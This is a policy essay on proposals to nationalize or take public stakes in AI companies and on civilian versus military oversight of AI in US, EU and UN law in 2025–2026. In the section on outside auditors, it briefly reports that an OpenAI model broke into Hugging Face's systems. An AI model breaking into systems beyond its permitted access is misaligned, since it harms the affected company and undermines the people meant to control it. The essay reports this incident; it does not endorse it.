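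Aschenbrenner made the riskiest forecast, because he named a particular kind of project and roughly when it would start. The Super Intelligence Force shows why the criteria for judging that forecast correct matter. Its name fits and an intelligence chief runs it, but it coordinates policy and isn't building anything. The Pentagon's plan for its own data centres would be closer to what he predicted if Congress paid for it.

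Other people who have checked his forecasts also leave this one open. In a comment on Jamie Harris's March 2026 evaluation, *How did Leopold do*, the maker of a scorecard website rated him on track for AI's abilities and for spending, but wrong for predicting that openly available models would fade, since Chinese ones were only about three to six months behind the best. That person's later post, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, set out in advance what would change each verdict, which makes it harder to change the criteria later.

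All these forecasts would be easier to grade if they had included probabilities. One common method, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gave a government project by 2028 a 60% chance and another gave it 20%. If no project appeared, their scores would be 0.36 and 0.04. If a forecaster had said only that they expected a project, it would be hard to say how wrong they were.

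### Escalation in stages

The Cairo Review published a more detailed version of the soft-nationalization thesis in July 2026. It expects the US government to tighten its hold on the labs in three stages:

1. Visibility: labs have to report on their models, their large computing clusters and any serious incidents, and meet security standards.
2. Conditional permission: the government has a say over some training runs and releases, over who may use risky abilities, and over whether a lab may publish a model's weights.
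3. Operational integration: labs do some development in secret, depend on defence contracts, and give the government priority in a crisis.

A takeover would become a serious option only if all this failed or a disaster happened. Until then, the essay predicts that the labs will become more like defence contractors, with private owners, security clearances and much secret work.

So far, events haven't followed this order. Claude was running on classified networks, which is part of the third stage, long before the government stopped any release. The main reporting duty, which is part of the first stage, had ended by January 2025. A government can gain one kind of control while giving up another, so the stages are more useful as a list of the kinds of control than as a sequence.

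The essay also names four events that could push Washington further. The first is a model that crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, especially if its own maker thinks general release is unsafe. Mythos had already come close to this when the essay appeared, so this item partly explains what had just happened. The second is officials learning too late about a major training run or a jump in abilities, which could easily happen with models that labs keep for internal use.

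The third event is military dependence, which would lead the state to demand guaranteed access and the right to override a company's limits. The Pentagon made a similar demand of Anthropic, but then said it had largely replaced Claude within months. The Pentagon seems to depend more on having some frontier model than on any particular company. The last event is a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

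None of the four has a date or a measure, so almost any alarming news could count. A stricter forecast would be, for example, that by the end of 2028 federal law will require approval before some models are released. The essay predicted that the Fable dispute would strengthen the case for clearer powers and mandatory reporting. The dispute may have done so, but Congress had passed no such law by early December 2026.

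AI companies have themselves made part of the case for state control. The Cairo Review points out that a lab that calls its model too dangerous for general release has accepted that some models aren't ordinary products. Leading figures in the industry have also compared AI to nuclear weapons. Jensen Huang of Nvidia rejects the comparison because his company's chips have many peaceful uses, though he also has a commercial interest in selling them.

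### Proposals for public ownership

Soft nationalization would leave most of the profits with private shareholders. Much of the argument for public ownership is about sharing those profits, and some is about power.

The Trump administration had already taken shares in Intel. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give nine companies about $2 billion for quantum computing, again in exchange for shares, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026). On June 5, Trump confirmed that he was considering something similar for AI and spoke of the public becoming "a partner". Under the plan, OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that could pay dividends to American households. White House officials had reportedly been discussing the idea with Sam Altman for more than a year, but there was still no legal mechanism for it, according to *Trump eyes public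 stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026).

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, explains that a company might offer its own shares because a small gift could be cheaper than strict regulation, a breakup or a public backlash. A more generous explanation, which could also be true, is that OpenAI's leaders expect AI to make a few people very rich and want others to benefit too.

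#### The Sanders plan

Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, wants the public to own half of each large AI company. His June 18 bill would make AI companies with more than $200 million in yearly sales give 50% of their stock to a sovereign wealth fund as a one-time tax, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business. The fund could not sell its shares or bail out AI companies.

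Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, argues that the public deserves a share because AI draws on the knowledge and creative work of tens of millions of people. The president would choose seven commissioners from a bipartisan list, subject to Senate confirmation, and they would use the fund's votes to block harmful decisions. Sanders said this would let the public "stand up and say no". He told NPR, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, that Altman was "not enthusiastic".

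The promised payments would be hard to deliver at first. Paying out five per cent of $7 trillion each year would take $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each American. Since the fund couldn't sell shares, Sanders expects the money to come from company dividends. But private shareholders would own the other half of the companies and would normally get the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year. That is more than twice what four American technology giants spent on AI in 2025. Sanders accepts that many AI companies don't make a profit.

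The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, and even a Democratic Congress would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Trump said, though, that he and Sanders weren't "that far apart" on economics. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) calls the Republican interest in state shareholdings hypocritical.

#### Confiscation

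The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to take the AI companies without paying for them. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that shouldn't belong to a few rich men. After some readers thought he wanted a bailout, he wrote in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners "should get nothing". He sees the issue as whether the people or the owners are sovereign. He quotes a senior Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. This is his most persuasive evidence, because few people who believed that estimate would leave the technology in private hands.

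Ackerman suggests using the Defense Production Act, but it no longer lets the government requisition property. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Opponents of the Sanders plan would probably cite this requirement too, arguing that a 50% tax on stock is really a seizure.

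Confiscation also might not reduce the danger. Ackerman worries that AI companies are becoming part of the security state, but his plan would give their models to the same government. If the models could kill everyone, a new owner would still have to decide whether to keep building them. MeriTalk reports that Sanders has also backed a ban on superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. A ban deals with that danger more directly than confiscation does.

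### Senate drafts that mention nationalization

The word "nationalization" has also appeared in Senate proposals, though none of them would have the government take over a company. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would require developers of advanced AI to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

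The programme would also have to propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". Senator Marsha Blackburn's much longer draft of March 2026 would include the Hawley bill, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026).

According to Reason (2025), Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the Hawley bill "a federally mandated veto point". This goes further than the bill's text, which bans a release if the developer doesn't take part in testing or share information, but not if the model does badly. The department could still delay a release by asking for more material. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* praises the bill's mention of nationalization as a sign that the senators take superintelligence seriously. MIRI is a research institute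 that has long warned about the dangers of superintelligence.

The wording would create an official plan for nationalization without committing anyone to anything. In a crisis, politicians often adopt whatever plan is ready.

### The case against state control

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argued against all these ideas in June 2026. He opposes small government shareholdings as well as full ownership because he thinks both replace competition with political decisions.

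He first argues that competition among many companies shows which products work. Some of today's leading AI companies were unknown a few years ago, and officials choosing whom to support might never have picked them. This is a good argument against backing a single national project, but a weaker one against a fund that held the same small share of every large lab, since it wouldn't have to choose among them. The government can also favour some companies without owning any, for example by choosing which ones get early access to a model.

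Thierer's second worry is that companies will compete for officials' favour. He cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who warned in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry tends to equate the public's interest with that of the existing companies. Kahn later ran the board that controlled American airline routes and fares, and decided that abolishing it was the best way to help passengers. But the board regulated airlines without owning them, so its history is at least as much a warning about licensing AI models as about buying shares in the labs.

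The same is true of much of his evidence from communications. He blames licensing, price controls and protected monopolies for decades of stagnation in American telephones and broadcasting. Customers did have few choices, but the telephone monopoly's research arm, Bell Labs, invented the transistor, and public money paid for the early internet. State involvement seems to have worked better when governments funded research than when they kept out competitors.

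Thierer also thinks state control would weaken the United States against China. Private companies pay for most American AI development, and even the Chinese government has left its best labs largely in private hands. Supporters of nationalization could point out that the US government built the atomic bomb faster than any rival, but in 1942 it had no successful private bomb makers to disrupt, as it would with AI companies today.

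Thierer's argument about free speech is the most convincing. People increasingly get information from AI models, so an official who could influence a model's answers would have a powerful tool for propaganda. Thierer reports that the Trump administration used its golden share in US Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open, and he expects similar pressure over models' answers. He also accuses Brendan Carr, who heads the agency that licenses broadcasters, of threatening stations over their coverage. Such threats don't require the government to own shares, so keeping AI companies private wouldn't be enough to protect speech. Courts and clear laws would have to provide much of that protection.

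### Whether shares give control

Several of these arguments assume an owner decides what a company does. Shareholders normally elect directors and vote on things like mergers, but they don't vote on whether to release a model. The government's Intel shares give it little say in the company, unlike its golden share in US Steel. The government needed no shares to take Fable 5 off the market.

Even with half the votes, Sanders's commissioners would need directors who shared their views and understood the technology well enough to question the managers. They could probably stop a merger, but stopping a dangerous training run would be harder, because the staff might start it before any director heard about it. A law requiring certain tests would apply to every lab, including those too small for the fund, and wouldn't depend on who sat on the board.

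A government that owns shares also has a reason to go easy on the company. Kalash argues that it can't credibly be shareholder, customer and regulator at once unless it keeps those roles firmly apart. At the $850 billion valuation Stan gives for OpenAI, a 5% stake would be worth $42.5 billion. If a safety decision cut the share price by 10%, the government would lose about $4.25 billion on paper, more than 400 times the yearly budget of the centre that tests the models. Under the Sanders plan, the same fall across all the companies could cut each American's payment from about $1,000 to $900, so voters might also dislike strict safety rules.

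Kalash proposes a separate public fund with few or no voting rights, kept apart from the ministries that buy or regulate AI. The companies would get no exemption from competition law and no promise of rescue. This would reduce the conflict, but a fund without voting rights couldn't block company decisions, which is the power Sanders wants most.

If the aim is only to share the money, ordinary taxes could do that too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested paying for income support through taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains, and Thierer also prefers broad taxes to public ownership. The state would still have some interest in the companies' profits, as it has with every taxpayer, but officials deciding whether a company's model was safe would not have to consider its share price.

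## Whether civilian bodies can lead

A government's shares in AI companies would do little to settle how its own army may use their models. Somebody still has to write the rules and check whether the army follows them. A civilian body needs legal authority, evidence, skilled staff, independence from the product and enough time to do this well. It can lose any of these even if nobody decides to put the military in charge.

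### What the laws leave out

The EU AI Act's *Article 2* excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private company. Under *Recital 24*, part of the explanatory text that helps courts interpret the law, a developer that sells the same model to hospitals and armies has to meet the Act's requirements, but the army's own use of that model is exempt. If the police borrow a system that the army built for itself, the Act applies, and the police have to make sure the system complies.

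The exemption therefore depends on the use, not the product. This makes sense for AI, because the military and civilian versions may be identical. The drafters based the exemption on the EU treaty's rule on national security, and also on their view that international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force.

Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that the Act's exemption for national security goes further than the EU's highest court allows. In 2020 the court ruled that governments are exempt from EU law on security grounds only for what they do entirely by themselves, and that EU law applies when they make private companies take part. Few security agencies can build advanced AI without companies, so the court's rule would exempt much less. Vogiatzoglou also worries that governments will stretch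 "national security" to cover things like border control. Data protection law still limits them, and a developer might find it cheaper to make one system that complies than a separate one for security agencies.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, has an AI treaty with an even simpler exemption. Under the text that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature, a country doesn't have to apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", and the treaty doesn't cover national defence at all. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a "blanket exemption". The drafters had little choice about defence because the organization's founding statute excludes it, as the European Commission (2025) explains. Security agencies must still respect human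 rights law, and people can take some complaints to the European Court of Human Rights. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU ratified the treaty in May 2026.

The United States has no general AI law, so its exemptions are in rules that the White House budget office (OMB) sets for government agencies. Since April 2025 civilian agencies have had to report publicly on the risks of their "high-impact" AI and on any waivers from the safeguards, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. These rules don't cover national security systems, which other policies govern, according to Mondaq's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy*. The rules on buying AI have the same exemption.

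In June 2026 President Trump replaced the main one of those other policies with a new memorandum, NSPM-11, which Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes as a shift in priority from careful governance to fast adoption. The memorandum also tells agency heads to end agreements with companies whose "pattern of conduct" conflicts with the administration's policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Military AI still has rules despite the American exemption, but a president can rewrite them without asking Congress.

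### Secrecy

American agencies must publish lists of how they use AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) excludes uses in national security systems and in the intelligence agencies. The lists therefore show how a health agency uses AI, but not how the NSA does.

Some of this secrecy is necessary, since a list of the NSA's tools would help its targets. But officials can also use secrecy to hide mistakes, and judges may not look closely. In 1953 the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its report on a bomber crash that had killed civilian engineers, because the aircraft carried secret equipment. The justices didn't read the report. It became public decades later, and it described poor maintenance and contained little about the equipment.

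Congress has more access than the public, but it often has to know what to ask for. The 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), part of a yearly series of laws that set policy for the Pentagon, ordered the department to set up a committee of senior officials by April 1 to prepare for very advanced AI. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by the end of June that the committee existed. That doesn't necessarily mean its creation was secret, because Congress had not required anyone to announce it.

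Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August, lawmakers complained about the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy while the White House and AI companies worked on secret safety measures. Outside researchers also lost evidence when CAISI stopped publishing.

### Staff, pay and clearances

Ordinary US government salaries stop at about $200,000 a year, and a leading AI lab may pay an experienced researcher several times that. Defence agencies have the same problem, but Congress has given them more ways around it. DARPA can recruit scientists and engineers outside the usual hiring rules, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill dated December 8, has a section to improve that authority. Congress almost always passes a defence authorization act each year,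 which gives the Pentagon a regular chance to ask for such help, while a small testing centre in the Commerce Department has no bill of its own.

Civilian testers may also need security clearances before they can see the most important evidence. Getting clearances can take a long time, and an agency that relies on another department for them lets that department decide who can check its work. The Oppenheimer case shows that civilians can abuse the power over clearances too.

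Independent checking is short of money even inside the Pentagon. The department's 2027 budget request would cut funding for its office that tests weapons under realistic conditions by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee on advanced AI got no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will delegate the work to people with less authority, and that it may meet only three or four times before its report is due in January 2027.

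### Judging a product you depend on

The director of the NSA decides which AI models need a government review, and the NSA also uses Mythos to look for flaws in computer systems. An agency in this position might be too lenient with a lab because it doesn't want to lose a useful tool. It might also be too strict about who else gets the model, because a hacking tool is more valuable to spies if their targets can't use it to fix their own software. Outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the agency had done either, since the tests are secret.

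The Pentagon has a similar conflict. Its chief digital and AI officer leads both the team that must set standards for judging AI models and a task force meant to speed up their adoption. The Atomic Energy Commission's history is discouraging, though some officials can do both jobs honestly.

Renting technology makes it harder to judge, because an army that rents its analysis tools has less reason to train people who understand how they work. Toh and Mullins report that parts of the military rely so heavily on a single vendor that they have little freedom to switch, even to a more secure product. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* criticizes Congress for doing nothing about subscriptions to surveillance and targeting systems.

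### Urgency

Hegseth wants new commercial models in military use within 30 days of their release. Under the 2026 NDAA, the Pentagon has until June 2027 to finish its standards for judging models and until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. It could install several generations of models before then. The assessments cover only systems with at least 500 users a year, so a targeting system for a few dozen specialists might be exempt.

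The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons normally requires senior officials to approve such a weapon before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive this for an "urgent military need". That is reasonable if troops are under attack and a new defence could save them. But a waiver can last for years after the emergency, and Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to require a new notice whenever the department extends one.

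Officials in a race are tempted to skip reviews because they see the delay immediately but never see the accidents that reviews prevent. Even if Hegseth is right about speed in general, his point could justify only faster reviews, with more testers and firm deadlines.

### The case for a security lead

The people who know best whether an AI model can break into a power grid mostly work for agencies that carry out such attacks themselves. They see foreign attacks that never become public, and they know something about what rival countries' models can do. A civilian tester without this knowledge could miss a serious danger or raise the alarm about an ability that every major spy agency already has.

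Labs also need help against foreign spies. A company can't easily tell which of its employees a foreign intelligence service is trying to recruit, but American counterintelligence sometimes can. The 2026 NDAA requires the NSA director to write guidance on protecting AI systems from theft and sabotage by foreign states, according to the website Legis1. Another section requires security standards for the Pentagon's AI contractors against dangers such as disloyal staff and poisoned training data. A lab that meets those standards for its military work would probably protect much of its civilian business the same way. Banks similarly benefited when the NSA strengthened the DES encryption standard against a secret method of attack.

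Soldiers also have good reason to demand reliable AI, since their lives may depend on it. Defence laws do get passed, and most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has been part of the annual defence bill, according to Kraus (2026) in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. Many supporters of civilian control might reasonably accept a security lead if the realistic alternative is no federal rules.

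These arguments are strongest for hacking and theft. Even there, the agencies' knowledge mostly justifies giving them an important advisory role, as Britain does with its testing institute. The agencies have no special knowledge of whether a model gives safe medical advice or how closely a government should watch its citizens.

Another weakness of the argument about reliability is that a system can do exactly what its buyer wants and still harm other people. A surveillance system that never makes mistakes may be more dangerous to a free society than one that often fails. Contractor standards don't apply to labs without Pentagon contracts, and the Pentagon may lower them when it is in a hurry. The law requires the Pentagon to weigh better security against "slowing down" AI development.

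### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The EU left the use of AI in lethal force to international law, but governments have made little progress on writing such law for autonomous weapons. The 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. Russia delayed the opening by disputing observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

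More than 100 countries wanted a new law. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. But the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. After an all-night session, the talks ended shortly before 5 a.m. on November 21. The members agreed only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

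Accounts differ on who was responsible. Stanciuc and Bot Mutiny mention Russia's objections, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blames large arms producers, including the United States. Both could be right, since other governments with doubts can stay fairly quiet once Russia has objected.

Requiring consensus doesn't always prevent a ban. In 1995 the convention's members agreed to outlaw blinding laser weapons before armies relied on them, but many armies already want autonomous weapons. Countries that favour a treaty could negotiate one without Russia and the United States, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. However, the largest military powers never joined those treaties, and five countries bordering Russia have recently left the landmine treaty because they fear an attack.

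The laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. But the EU, the Council of Europe and the United States have kept these weapons out of their civilian rules for AI, and UN talks haven't supplied the missing rules. That leaves the Pentagon's own directive, which NSPM-11 required Hegseth to update within 90 days.

### Designs for civilian authority

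Reformers have several ways to strengthen civilian authority, and parts of each appeared in bills, laws or agreements in 2025 and 2026:

| Design | What it counters | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| A testing body that Congress creates by law, with its own clearances | Secrecy, lack of expert staff | A House bill of June 2026 would create the body by law; the Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025 would put a testing programme in the Energy Department |
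| A licensing commission | Lack of legal authority, urgency | Partly in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which would ban releases by developers that refuse testing |
| Outside auditors | An agency's dependence on the product it judges | A voluntary agreement of September 2026 |
| Legislative committees with access to secrets | Secrecy | The 2026 NDAA and earlier ones require some reports |
| Limits on military use in defence laws | Exemptions | House and Senate drafts of the 2027 NDAA, and a separate Senate bill |

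#### A testing body and a licensing commission

A law could protect a testing body from abolition, but to judge secret evidence the body would also need secure offices, competitive salaries and the power to grant its staff security clearances. The Energy Department already has that power, which goes back to the Atomic Energy Commission. This is a practical argument for putting AI testing there, as Senators Hawley and Blumenthal propose. But the department also builds nuclear weapons, so it would have to keep its testers independent of its weapons work.

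A licensing commission could refuse to let a company release a model, which CAISI can't do. It could also protect reviews from pressure to hurry if the law gave it a fixed time to decide. The main risks are that it would grow too close to the companies it licensed, and that small competitors couldn't afford the process. Congress would also have to decide whether the armed forces need a licence, because if they didn't, they could use models that the commission considered too dangerous for anyone else.

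In autumn 2026 such a commission had poor prospects. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump opposed new federal legislation on AI and Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that fast technological change had "rendered obsolete" the ideas of an earlier congressional task force. Fast change is a reason not to write technical details into law, but a commission could update its own standards.

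#### Outside auditors

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the September accord. Besides the audits, they promised that a separate board committee at each company would review reports on the company's internal controls. The accord has no means of enforcement.

Auditors could still help, because companies face pressure to hurry as well. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff warnings about its models' security months before one of the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. An outside auditor might have taken those warnings more seriously, though not if it feared losing OpenAI as a client. A law could reduce this problem by having a public body choose the auditors.

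Audits would reveal little about military use, because an auditor hired by a lab can see no more of a classified network than the lab can. Congress would have to give auditors security clearances and a legal right to examine that use.

#### Legislative committees

Congress's strongest measures so far are reporting requirements. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees within 30 days of waiving its directive on autonomous weapons. The notice must be unclassified but can include a classified annex. Earlier laws require a briefing whenever the directive changes and, until 2029, yearly reports on the approval and use of lethal autonomous weapons.

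These requirements give Congress evidence but don't let it stop anything directly. Members can cut a programme's money or change the law, but they usually can't tell voters what they learned in secret. Much of the oversight depends on members continuing to ask for information. In March 2026, for example, Senator Jim Banks requested a briefing on the committee for advanced AI. The reports also go to the defence committees, whose members often have bases or weapons factories in their states and may care less about privacy than members of other committees.

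#### Limits in defence laws

Defence laws probably offer the most realistic route, because they can cover the military uses that other AI rules leave out. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 NDAA that would turn much of the Pentagon's directive into law. The draft would require a way for people to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, records of how each weapon chose its targets, and a register of failures and near misses. It would bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but would allow it to help choose nuclear targets.

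The text came largely from Democrats, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. Senator Mark Kelly contributed a provision to keep people in charge of lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. This suggests the two parties can agree on military AI even when they can't agree on AI in general.

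But the draft is much less restrictive than Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons. It keeps the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which can allow a weapon to choose its own targets after a person has assessed the situation and sent it out. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House draft included a request that the Pentagon update its policy within a year and identify the people responsible for each use of force. The House Armed Services Committee added a plan to deploy new AI models quickly and a programme for reporting AI incidents.

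Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would set stricter procedures. A senior official would have to approve high-risk uses in writing, after realistic testing and a legal review. These would include AI that supports lethal targeting, hacking outside the Pentagon's own networks and some analysis of people inside the United States. The Pentagon would have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before first deploying each kind of system, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. The Pentagon would still be applying Congress's rules to itself, because the approving official would work there.

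The Senate committee's draft is less specific than the other Democratic proposals about surveillance of Americans, Anthropic's other concern. Limits on surveillance matter most to civilians. A defence bill may be the easiest way to get rules for military AI through Congress, but it gives privacy advocates less influence than a law the judiciary committees helped write.
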